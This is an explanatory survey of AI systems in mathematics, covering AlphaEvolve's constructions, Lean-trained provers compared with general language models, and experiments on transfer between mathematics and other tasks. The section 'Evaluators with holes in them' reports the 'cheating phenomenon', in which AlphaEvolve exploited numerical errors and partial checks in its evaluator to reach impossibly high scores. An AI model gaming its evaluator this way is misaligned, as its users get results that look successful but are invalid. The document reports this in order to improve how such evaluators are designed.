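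Hints from experts changed AlphaEvolve's results a great deal, for example in its search for small Nikodym sets. A set of points in a plane of $q\times q$ points is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. When $q$ is the square of a prime, mathematicians can leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about $q\log q$. When the team ran the experiment again and told it that $q^{3/2}$ was possible, without explaining how, it immediately found sets that left out some fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and it eventually matched the full amount. For $q=101^2$, ignoring constant factors, $q\log q$ is about 94,000 points and $q^{3/2}$ is about a million.

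AlphaEvolve needed more help with the second case, difference bases. A difference base for $n$ is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 to $n$. For example, 0, 1, 4 and 6 give every difference from 1 to 6. Mathematicians want the square of the set's size, divided by $n$, to be as small as possible. The example gives $16/6\approx2.667$. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers every difference from 1 to 6,166. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record alone, but it reached 2.6390 after the team showed it code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction.

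Singer's construction was almost certainly in the model's training text. If so, AlphaEvolve had access to the relevant information but didn't use it for this goal until someone pointed it to the construction. For the Nikodym sets, a smaller hint was enough, since it needed only a target, though to an expert the exponent $3/2$ is itself a clue to the method. Even when a world model contains the answer, the planner has to search in the right place, and in both cases a person directed it there.

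Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the person using it was an expert on the problem. They also got better at prompting it over time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. This is consistent with the estimate of a few hours per problem, because somebody who already knows what works can set up the next problem quickly.

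AlphaEvolve fell short on other problems. It struggled to build long polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1 whose size stays nearly constant on the unit circle, and its results got worse beyond about 40 terms. It also found no counterexamples to Sidorenko's, Sendov's or Crouzeix's conjectures, though these may be true and so have none. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it is good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, where the obstacle was the time needed to combine standard ideas. They don't think it is the right tool when a problem needs a deep new insight.

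It also finds examples without proving they are the best possible. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports an optimal tiling for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A contestant would also have to prove that no other tiling does better.

### Evaluators with holes in them

AlphaEvolve maximises whatever its evaluator computes, which may differ from what its user wants. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, the evaluator numerically estimated the integrals used in the score. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions for which the estimates were wrong and the scores impossibly high. If they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, a restriction that worked on similar problems.

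They call this the "cheating phenomenon" and saw it elsewhere. One common cause was an evaluator that checked a condition at only some points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must never be negative and the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers. The function $(x-3)(x-4)$ passes, but it equals $-0.25$ at $x=3.5$. For one problem the team wrote a fast evaluator with rounding errors and a slow one with exact fractions, and weighed speed against reliability.

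Lean has no such weakness when it checks a proof, although somebody still has to state the right theorem. An evaluator for extremal problems must also reward partial progress. In one of the 67 problems, the goal is to find cylinders that all touch one another. Counting the pairs that touch gives an accurate score, but most small movements of a cylinder don't change the count, so the search gets no guidance. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster. FunSearch also needs an evaluator that rewards partial progress, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues exclude theorem proving from its scope because they don't know how to score a partial proof.

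This weakens the idea that a designer can swap the goal without changing anything else. Although the formula for choosing actions works with any $U$, people using AlphaEvolve have to reshape $U$ until this particular planner can find programs with progressively higher scores. The new version must still lead to the object they wanted.

### Does the evolution matter?

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether the elaborate search is necessary. One of their baselines repeatedly asks a language model for a solution from scratch and keeps the best. The other generates a batch of programs, randomly selects some that ran successfully, regardless of score, to include in the next prompt, and repeats. Since AlphaEvolve isn't public, they compared the baselines with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. All three methods used Gemini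 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The table shows four of the nine, with AlphaEvolve's own figures for reference.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sampling in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square, sum of radii (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Points spread so that the smallest triangle is large (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
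| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Sampling in batches matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and plain repeated sampling did so on four. Batch sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, although AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget. The clear exception is the kissing number problem, where a good answer extends a known arrangement and no method came near the record on a $20 budget.

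ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so small differences mean little, and other studies report different results. In its own circle-packing tests, *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) found that a weighted choice of which programs to improve beat both random search and always building on the best program. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that the simple baselines did worse than AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in the three domains it tested. It also proposes another simple method, again with a fixed model, and reports that this method is competitive.

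FunSearch without evolution was just repeated sampling, and it did badly, possibly because Codey needed to build up an optimiser in small steps, while a Gemini 2.5 model can write a decent one at the first attempt. If so, better pretraining has replaced some of the need for selection. The comparison is only suggestive, because the problems and budgets also differed.

Part of the remaining work may be ordinary tuning. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) took a program from the middle of a run on a mathematical problem and used a standard method to adjust its numerical settings. The tuned program often equalled or beat the best score from the whole run. On these problems, the language model seems to matter most early, when it changes the structure of the program.

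In experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, what people wrote before the search began affected the results more than the choice of search method did. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains a lot of advice, such as using circles of different sizes and putting larger ones near the middle. ShinkaEvolve reached its published record in all three runs with that prompt, but in one of three with a bare description of the problem.

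How people formulated the problem had an even clearer effect. The uncertainty inequality in the table limits how early a function and its Fourier transform can both stop taking negative values. Novikov and colleagues listed AlphaEvolve's improvement from 0.3523 to 0.3521 among their new records. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same budget.

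Neither figure was the best known. Georgiev and colleagues cite an earlier bound of 0.32831 and unpublished work that reached 0.3102. They gave AlphaEvolve the formulation behind the 0.32831 bound, and it found a bound of 0.3216. The function behind 0.3102 seems to lack a kind of smoothness that every function in that formulation has, so AlphaEvolve may be unable to find it unless someone reformulates the problem.

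## Provers trained on Lean compared with general language models

AlphaProof learned from formal proofs for 80,000 TPU-days, while FunSearch and AlphaEvolve used language models without further training for the task. Measuring what this training adds requires testing a specialised prover and a general model on the same theorems. In 2026, four research groups, mostly at universities, published such comparisons, using models they had not trained themselves.

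Four comparisons of specialised provers with general language models appear to give conflicting results. In one, a specialised prover beat a general model four times its size by 29 percentage points. In another, every general model beat every specialised prover on single proof steps. All four comparisons included Goedel-Prover-V2, an openly available prover.

### How a general model becomes a Lean prover

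Yong Lin and colleagues made Goedel-Prover-V2 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned Alibaba's general language models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on Lean proofs, using expert iteration and self-correction.

In expert iteration, the model writes proofs for a large set of formal statements, Lean checks them, and the developers fine-tune the model on the ones that pass. The improved model can then prove statements it failed on before, and those proofs become training data for the next round. In self-correction, the model receives a failed proof with Lean's error messages and learns to write a repaired version. Goedel-Prover writes a whole proof as one piece of text, while AlphaProof works tactic by tactic.

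DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is available at three stages of training, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what each stage adds. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on 321 new undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 fields, 298 of which have Lean statements. The base version proved 1.25%. After fine-tuning on example proofs, it proved 9.06%, and after reinforcement learning it proved 11.25%. Adding a tree search during proof attempts raised this to 16.56%.

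These percentages correspond to 4, 29, 36 and 53 problems out of 320. If only 298 could be attempted, the true rates may be slightly higher. Of the 49 extra problems, example proofs accounted for 25, search for 17 and reinforcement learning for 7.

### The same model before and after

*When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (Nabi, Vogl and Nabi, 2026) provides the best-matched comparison. It tested each Goedel prover against the Qwen3 model it was made from, and also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model from Anthropic. The test was miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems stated in Lean. Each model had up to 32 attempts at a problem, and after a failure it received its previous proof and up to ten of Lean's error messages.

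| Model | No added context | With knowledge graph | With library search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33 (6.8%) | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 (12.7%) | 48 | 62 | 46 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 205 (42.0%) | 219 | 204 | 205 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 237 (48.6%) | 234 | 235 | 208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 365 (74.8%) | 358 | 359 | 366 |

Lean training added 35 points at the smaller size and 36 at the larger. Making the general model four times larger added only 6.

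The other columns show the results when Nabi and colleagues put mathematical knowledge in the prompt. The knowledge graph contains 364 basic theorems and definitions from Mathlib, with 9,434 labelled links between them, such as "generalises" or "is analogous to". For each problem, the model under test picked the five most relevant entries, and the program added those and their neighbours to the prompt. The library search instead looked up Mathlib results by name and supplied their exact Lean statements.

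The largest gain from either was 14 problems, or 2.9 points, for the smaller Goedel prover. Qwen3-32B solved 14 fewer problems with the knowledge graph. Goedel-32B fell from 237 to 208, mostly because the longer prompts overflowed its context window on 28 problems. So fine-tuning gave Goedel-Prover something other than a short list of theorems that a prompt could supply. A better search might still help more, since this one only matched names, and a weak model may have chosen poor entries.

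Yuan and colleagues also tried hints that named the correct theorem or strategy for each problem. These helped two general DeepSeek models and substantially hurt two first-generation Goedel provers. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the table, where the small specialised prover gained and the larger general model lost. The kind of context seems to matter as much as the kind of model, because one expert-written hint is very different from a long block of theorems that the model selected itself.

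Nabi and colleagues' set-up favoured the Goedel provers in some ways. Self-correction training teaches a model to repair proofs from error messages, as the set-up required. The smaller Goedel prover could also write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt and the larger one 4,096, while the Qwen3 models had 2,000. Nabi and colleagues say that each limit exceeds the length of that model's longest verified proof, but this is weak reassurance, because a model can't complete a proof longer than its limit. They also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. A Qwen3 model with thinking on and a higher limit might well close some of the gap, but the gap is large. Goedel-32B solved nearly four times as many problems as Qwen3-32B with about twice the token limit.

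Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Goedel-32B by 26 points with the same 2,000-token limit as Qwen3, so token limits can't explain its lead over the specialised provers.

The two kinds of model can write very different proofs of the same problem. One of the easier problems is to prove that if $n$ leaves remainder 5 on division by 7, then $5n$ leaves remainder 4. Sonnet's entire proof was `omega`, a tactic that settles statements about whole-number arithmetic. Goedel-8B stated nine nested intermediate claims, eight of which just repeated the assumption or the goal, before doing the calculation. Both proofs are valid, and Sonnet clearly did not lack knowledge of Lean's tools.

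### Single steps from a calculus textbook

A complete proof requires a plan as well as correct Lean for every step. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by splitting the textbook solutions of 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 steps. Each step becomes a small theorem, with everything the solution has established so far as assumptions and the next claim as the goal.

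In one example, the model has to prove that $f'(x)=-f'(-x)$, given that $f$ is differentiable and $f(x)=f(-x)$ for every $x$. This follows by differentiating both sides of the second assumption. Someone else has already decided that this is useful to prove, so the model only has to find a Lean proof.

Xie and colleagues compared eight models on 280 steps, balanced by topic and proof length, and on the 280 complete exercises that the steps came from. Each model wrote eight separate proofs per theorem, with up to 8,192 tokens for each proof and no error messages.

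| Model | Single steps | Complete exercises |
|---|---|---|
| *Specialised* | | |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 39.3% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 39.6% | 5.7% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 35.7% | 4.3% |
| *General* | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.0% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |

The weakest general model beat the best specialised prover by 25 points on single steps. The order is less clear on complete exercises. Goedel-Prover solved 20 of the 280 exercises, more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (14) and GLM-5.2 (9), and only the models from Anthropic and OpenAI did much better.

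The most obvious reason for the result on steps is size. The specialised provers have 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the general models are flagship systems that are newer and almost certainly many times larger. *ProofGap* has no matched pair like Qwen3-8B and Goedel-8B, so it can't show what Lean training does for a model of a given size. Nabi and colleagues' matched pairs can, and their data contain both of the results that seemed to conflict. Lean training helped greatly at a fixed size, but a stronger general model still came out ahead.

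Sonnet also beat the Goedel provers on complete problems in miniF2F, so the kind of task isn't needed to explain the general models' lead. It does help explain how the general models rank against each other. All five proved at least 97% of the steps whose reference proof takes one or two lines. When the reference proof took 16 lines or more, the rates ranged from 11.4% for GLM-5.2 to 65.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were weak at both long derivations and complete exercises, which require the model to organise an argument.

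The token limit may also have mattered more for complete exercises, since the 8,192 tokens must cover the model's reasoning as well as the proof. This limit could hold back a general model that reasons at length, or Goedel-8B, which had twice as many tokens per attempt in Nabi and colleagues' tests. Xie and colleagues report results for only one limit, so we can't tell how much it mattered.

Two other features could have biased the comparison. First, models had to return each proof inside JSON, a standard data format, and malformed replies counted as failures. This may have lowered scores by a few points for provers trained mainly on writing Lean. Second, GPT-5.6 Sol had translated the steps into Lean, so their phrasing may have suited it. But Claude Opus 4.8, which did none of the translating, got the same score on steps, so any such advantage was probably small.

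Among the models, only the specialised provers attempted the full set of 26,116 steps. Goedel-Prover proved 35.4% of them, while eight standard Lean tactics, each tried separately, proved a combined 11.2%. So the provers had learned more than when to use Lean's automated tactics. But Goedel-Prover proved only 4.3% of the 3,015 complete exercises.

### Knowing Lean and knowing mathematics

Proving a theorem in Lean takes knowledge of both mathematics and Lean, for specialised provers and general language models alike. A person might see how an argument should go without knowing which tactic to use, what Mathlib calls the relevant result, or what conditions that result requires. Someone who knows all of this might still not know how to begin the proof.

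Yuan and colleagues tested the two abilities separately by turning many of their Lean problems into questions in ordinary language. One problem concerns a random walk that moves up by 1 with probability $p$ and down by 1 otherwise, and stops when it reaches a lower level $a$ or an upper level $b$. In the Lean version, the model must prove a given formula for the expected number of steps. In the direct-answer version, it must give only the formula. In a multiple-choice version, it must choose the most useful of five results. The correct choice is the optional stopping theorem, which concerns the average value of a random process at the moment it stops.

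| Model | Lean proof | Direct answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base | 1.3% | 25.9% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, fine-tuned | 9.1% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, with reinforcement learning | 11.3% | 37.0% | 33.9% |
| Goedel-Prover, first generation, fine-tuned | 10.6% | 4.9% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (general) | 5.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (general) | 10.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% |

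GPT-5.4 and the first-generation Goedel-Prover proved the same share of the Lean problems, but GPT-5.4 answered 64% of the direct questions correctly and Goedel-Prover answered 5%. On multiple choice, Goedel-Prover did about as well as random guessing among five options. Two models with the same Lean score can therefore fail for different reasons.

Goedel-Prover's scores don't show that it lacks the mathematics, because fine-tuning only on Lean may have damaged its ability to follow an instruction such as "compute this quantity". GPT-5.4's low Lean score isn't due to Lean alone, because proving the formula for the random walk is harder than finding it.

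The stages of DeepSeek-Prover are easier to compare because they belong to one model family. As its Lean score rose from 1.3% to 11.3%, its direct-answer score rose from 25.9% to 37.0%, while its multiple-choice score fell from 53.1% to 33.9%. The direct-answer scores are consistent with a set of 81 questions, so the gain would be about nine questions. Training on formal proofs might have made the model better at calculation but worse at naming the theorem to use, or it might only have changed how well it handles each format.

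Yuan and colleagues also rewrote 30 problems so that they looked different but needed the same mathematics. For example, one original asks for a proof that the weighted averages of three given points form a particular triangle, and the rewritten version asks for a proof that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved six originals whose rewritten versions it failed, and never the reverse. GPT-5.4 proved two originals whose rewritten versions it failed, and one rewritten version whose original it failed. The numbers are small, and a model that proves more originals has more chances to fail a rewritten version, but the results suggest that some of the specialised prover's skill depends on familiar wording.

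In *MathAdv*, Goedel-Prover-V2 was the best prover, with 21.9% against 10.6% for GPT-5.4, which seems to be the opposite of the result in *ProofGap*. Goedel-Prover-V2 could use feedback from Lean, while GPT-5.4 wrote complete proofs without it. When GPT-5.4 was given Lean and a library search through an agent called Codex, it proved 21 more problems, which would still leave it behind. *MathAdv* also selected its problems differently. Contributors tried candidates on ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek to judge how revealing they were. If they preferred problems that those models failed, the selection partly explains the general models' low scores.

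### Common lemmas and abstract ones

A test made from gaps in Mathlib shows in more detail what each kind of model gets wrong. In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to read 109 Mathlib files and propose small, useful facts that seemed to be missing. GPT-5.1 also discarded proposals it judged false and repaired statements that Lean rejected. Liu and colleagues then removed statements that a single standard tactic could prove, which left 4,028. Each model had one attempt at each proof and two chances to repair it using Lean's error messages, and it could not look anything up.

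| Model | Foundational | Applied | Abstract | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 27.4% | 11.2% | 8.2% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 22.4% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 13.9% | 7.6% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 1.9% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 2.5% |

The foundational group covers subjects such as real analysis, sets and matrices. The applied group includes advanced probability, and the abstract group includes category theory and algebraic topology. Goedel-Prover was ahead by 5 points on the foundational group and behind by 10 on the abstract group.

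Liu and colleagues inspected failed proofs and found that GPT-5.1's main weakness was calling lemmas that don't exist. Goedel-Prover rarely made that mistake, but it couldn't build the longer structural arguments that the abstract statements needed. This supports the idea that Goedel-Prover knew the library better and GPT-5.1 reasoned better, though Liu and colleagues read examples and did not count each kind of error.

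Lean provers also differ in what they are good at. Liu and colleagues describe Kimina-Prover as trained mainly on competition problems and Goedel-Prover as trained on Mathlib. Kimina-Prover has more than twice as many parameters but did worse overall. They think library lemmas are closer to Mathlib's own code than to olympiad puzzles, so the similarity of the training material to the lemmas mattered even between two provers specialised in Lean.

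The models also complement each other. Of all the statements, 37.4% were proved by at least one of the seven models tested, nearly twice the share proved by the best single model. Experts who could use the full library and AI assistance proved 107 of a sample of 138 statements that no model had proved, so most of the remaining statements are probably true.

The test may favour GPT-5.1, which chose the statements and their wording. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the collection partly reflects what GPT-5.1 identified as missing. In a sample of 53 proposals that GPT-5.1 had rejected as false, 46% were valid, so the collection leaves out some true facts. If GPT-5.1 would also fail to prove those facts, its score is higher than it would be on a neutral sample.

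The results on single steps also don't fit the division between Lean and mathematics. Proving a step with its assumptions supplied tests little besides writing Lean, so specialised provers should have done best, but they did worst. One likely reason is that general models have improved quickly. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic documented GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 in the middle of 2026. By then, the best general models may have been better at Lean than an 8-billion-parameter specialist. This explanation remains a guess, because the two tests used different theorems, different sizes of Goedel-Prover and different rules. Running GPT-5.1 on the steps from *ProofGap* would help settle it.

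### Where the library runs out

Every system that Yuan and colleagues tested, including Codex, scored zero on topology. The collection has 25 topology problems. If all of them have Lean statements, a prover with Goedel-Prover-V2's average success rate would fail all 25 about once in 500 tries, so bad luck probably doesn't explain that prover's score.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that differences between fields may come from the training data and from what the formal library contains. Mathlib supplies both training examples and results that a proof can cite. If it covers little of a subject, a specialised prover has less to learn from, and every prover, general or specialised, has to prove basic facts that it could otherwise cite. AlphaProof's poor results in combinatorics may have a similar cause.

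Yuan and colleagues could not state 23 problems in Lean because Mathlib lacked the necessary material. In Riemannian geometry, the study of curved spaces, they cite the missing Bishop–Gromov inequality, a result about the volumes of balls. Similarly, in *MathlibLemma*, after repairs, Lean accepted 77% of the foundational statements that GPT-5.1 had judged correct, but only 61% of the abstract ones.

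The steps from the calculus textbook show a milder version of this. All three specialised provers did best on functions and limits, at 39% to 44%, and worst on integrals that depend on a parameter, at 18% to 20%. Parameter integrals were also among the hardest topics for the best general models, but GPT-5.6 Sol proved 31 of 40 such steps.

None of these studies can show whether the models fail at topology because Mathlib lacks the lemmas they need or because the mathematics is difficult. A direct test would add the missing lemmas and run the same models again without further training. If the scores rose, the models had lacked lemmas to cite. If they stayed at zero, possible causes would include too few training examples and arguments too hard for the models.

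### What the general models had learned

Size alone doesn't make a general model a good prover. In *MathlibLemma*, the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters proved 2.5% of the statements, while Goedel-32B, with about a seventh as many parameters, proved 17.7%. If this Qwen3 model is typical of models with no special training in Lean, then something besides size must explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol prove theorems well.

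General models' skill at Lean may come partly from Lean-specific training. Mathlib is public, so the code these models are trained on very probably includes it, and the companies that build them could also use Lean's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. The companies don't publish enough detail for outsiders to check. A model called "general" in these comparisons is sold for general use, but it may still have had domain-specific training.

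The specialised provers have some general training too. Goedel-Prover began as Qwen3, which had learned from ordinary text, and none of the four studies includes a prover of the same size trained on Lean from random weights. The studies therefore measure how much Lean training adds to a general model. Testing whether general knowledge helps a Lean prover would require comparing provers with and without general training. The closest experiment so far is AlphaGeometry 2's, in which starting from a model already trained on mathematics made no lasting difference to performance on geometry.

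## Experiments on whether training transfers between mathematics and other tasks

If mathematical goals draw on knowledge that also serves other goals, training on mathematics should improve performance on other tasks, and the reverse. To test this, researchers take a base model (usually a language model that has only been pretrained), train it further on tasks from one field, and compare it with the original on tasks from another. A gain in the second field is called transfer, and a loss is called forgetting or negative transfer.

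Training can improve a model's performance by teaching it facts, proof techniques or habits. In the proof about 17 points, the list of squares modulo 17 is a fact, and multiplying every number by 3 to swap joined and unjoined pairs is a technique. Treating "all joined" and "all unjoined" as separate cases is a habit, as are checking a result and backtracking after a mistake. Only facts resemble the contents of a world model. Habits change how an agent searches, so they belong more naturally to the planner. An experiment that finds transfer doesn't by itself show that the world model improved, because a model could become better at number theory without learning anything about numbers.

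### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, with that model's long thinking mode either on or off. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and was rewarded only for a correct final answer. The researchers then ran four tests in each of three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine), and non-reasoning tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

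| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation, thinking on | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, thinking off | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The middle column averages the four scores that the paper lists, since two of its printed averages don't match them.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the average in all three groups, while imitation more than halved the non-reasoning score in one version. But most of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test, ACPBench, on which the base model scored 10.7% and the three trained models scored between 65% and 69%. The model that imitated short solutions did best on this test, although it had improved little at mathematics. A base model has had no training in answering questions, so much of this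 jump may come from learning to give an answer in the expected form.

This one test also distorts the paper's summary measure, the Transferability Index:

$$\mathrm{TI}=100\times\frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

The paper reports a value of 79.6 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning. Recalculating it from the listed scores gives about 84, or about 15 without ACPBench. The model that imitated short solutions has the highest value in the comparison, 741.5, because it gained so little at mathematics that the denominator is tiny.

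The programming result is more persuasive. On LiveCodeBench the base model scored 29.7%, the two models trained by imitation scored 21.9% and 23.5%, and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 40.6%. If the gain came only from a change in answer format, the models trained by imitation would presumably have improved too.

Huan and colleagues also checked which tokens in each trained model's answers the base model would have ranked differently. In answers to a word problem about the weights of invented creatures, there were 15 such tokens after reinforcement learning and 390 after imitation. The 15 included "define", "add" and "now". The imitation-trained model's resignation email had 158 such tokens, including "Hmm" and many instances of "Wait". The model had picked up a style of deliberation and carried it over to a task where it was unnecessary and did harm.

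Other studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning on mathematics helps elsewhere. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that after 100 training steps accuracy had risen by 1.74 points on mathematics and fallen by 0.31 points on other fields. The gap widened as training went on and levelled off after about one pass through the data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Google's Gemma-3 on identical mathematics data, and their results moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Training on mathematics with *ROSS* (2026), a method in which a model relearns from its own past answers, improved Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on every code and instruction-following test. After training on code, the same model lost 1.77 points on the 2025 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, and gained 1.61 on the 2026 one.

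Two models respond to the same problems in opposite ways, which a property of mathematics alone can't explain. What each model had learned before must also matter, so any single transfer result is hard to generalise.

### From games and puzzles to mathematics

Experiments in the other direction can use training tasks that contain almost no mathematics. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three simple games against copies of themselves: noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. The only reward came from winning or losing. Training ran for 400 steps with 128 samples each. For comparison, other copies of the models were trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives the average over eight tests, six of them mainly mathematical and two covering science and general knowledge.

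| Model | Untrained | Imitating expert games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

For the smallest Qwen model, the average of the six mathematical tests rose from 32.4 to 42.9. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised its overall average to 43.4, most of the way to the result for all three games. Kuhn poker has only three cards and can't have taught the model much algebra, so the training must have taught it a way of working through problems or made it more likely to use what it had learned in pretraining.

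Liu and colleagues looked for such ways of working by having GPT-4.1 classify 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculation appeared in 78% of the games and only 28% of the solutions, as one might expect, since few mathematics problems call for it. In poker, the cases might be folding, which loses one chip, and calling with the lowest card, which is certain to lose two. In mathematics, a model trained on the games solved

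$$m^2+2\cdot3^n=m(2^{n+1}-1)$$

by setting $n$ to 0, 1, 2 and so on. It found $m=6$ and $m=9$ for $n=3$, and $m=9$ and $m=54$ for $n=5$. Splitting into cases is enough to find these answers. To show that no larger $n$ works, the model would need an argument about powers of 2 and 3, which poker doesn't teach.

These counts don't establish that the habits caused the improvement, because both rose during training and Liu and colleagues describe the examples as post-hoc analysis. A failed run gives some further evidence that the habits contributed. It lacked a correction that tracks the expected reward separately for each player's role, and the models stopped writing out their reasoning. Their answers shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. Reasoning at length before answering therefore seems to account for part of the gain.

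The gains also depended on the opponent. A model that played against random moves collapsed, and models that faced a fixed opponent learned to exploit it and then stopped improving. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but scores on the reasoning tests improved less than with self-play. Learning the rules of the games or going through reinforcement learning was evidently not enough to produce the gains seen with self-play.

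Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started from a low score and so had room to improve, but it gained only 2 points. It had already been trained to answer questions, whereas the models with the largest gains were base models. This fits the idea that self-play mostly teaches a base model to use abilities it already has, though five models from different families are too few to be sure.

Later work supports the result and adds conditions. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the results of game-tree searches. The model's average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its win rate in games it had never played rose from 15% to 45%, but the size of the transfer depended on the model and its thinking settings. *STRATAGEM* (2026) argues that a reward for winning doesn't separate reasoning that will transfer from tricks that work in one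 game, so it gives extra reward to games in which the reasoning is abstract. It reports particularly strong gains on competition mathematics. People again supplied some of the structure by deciding what counts as abstract.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) looks most closely at which reasoning habits matter for transfer. OLMo3, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on puzzles, with no mathematics at any stage after pretraining. By imitating puzzle solutions, it learned to plan, check, form hypotheses and backtrack, and it used these habits on mathematics too. Ordinary reinforcement learning then lengthened its chains of calculation and checking but made it backtrack less. A bonus for novelty preserved some of the backtracking and improved transfer to mathematics. The study covers one base model and one family of reinforcement learning methods, and it presents its analysis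 of habits as a diagnostic, not as proof of what caused each success.

### From physics to formal proofs

Physics looks like a better test of shared facts, since it concerns the world. In *PhysProver*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an existing Lean prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on physics. They collected 2,933 theorems from PhysLean, a library of physics written in Lean, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 29,330 more statements. Lean accepted 6,971 of the generated statements as well formed, and at least one of three provers could prove 2,608 of those. They then trained the prover on the 2,933 original theorems and these 2,608, 5,541 in total, by reinforcement learning for about eight hours on eight GPUs. The reward was whether Lean accepted the proof.

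The prover's success rate on 250 held-out physics theorems rose from 34.0% (85 theorems) to 36.4% (91). On the 244 mathematics problems in the test half of miniF2F, the number it solved rose from 167 to 170. It solved two more algebra problems and two more number theory problems from a standard collection called MATH, but its score on the 15 AIME problems fell from 8 to 7. The number solved in every other category stayed the same.

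Zhang and colleagues take these figures to suggest that physics training helps with medium problems and may not help with olympiad-level ones. The numbers are too small to support either conclusion. Each model had 16 attempts per problem, so a problem it solves only occasionally may be solved in one run and missed in the next. The study also didn't train a copy of the model for eight more hours on mathematics, so even a real gain might come from extra practice with Lean and not from physics.

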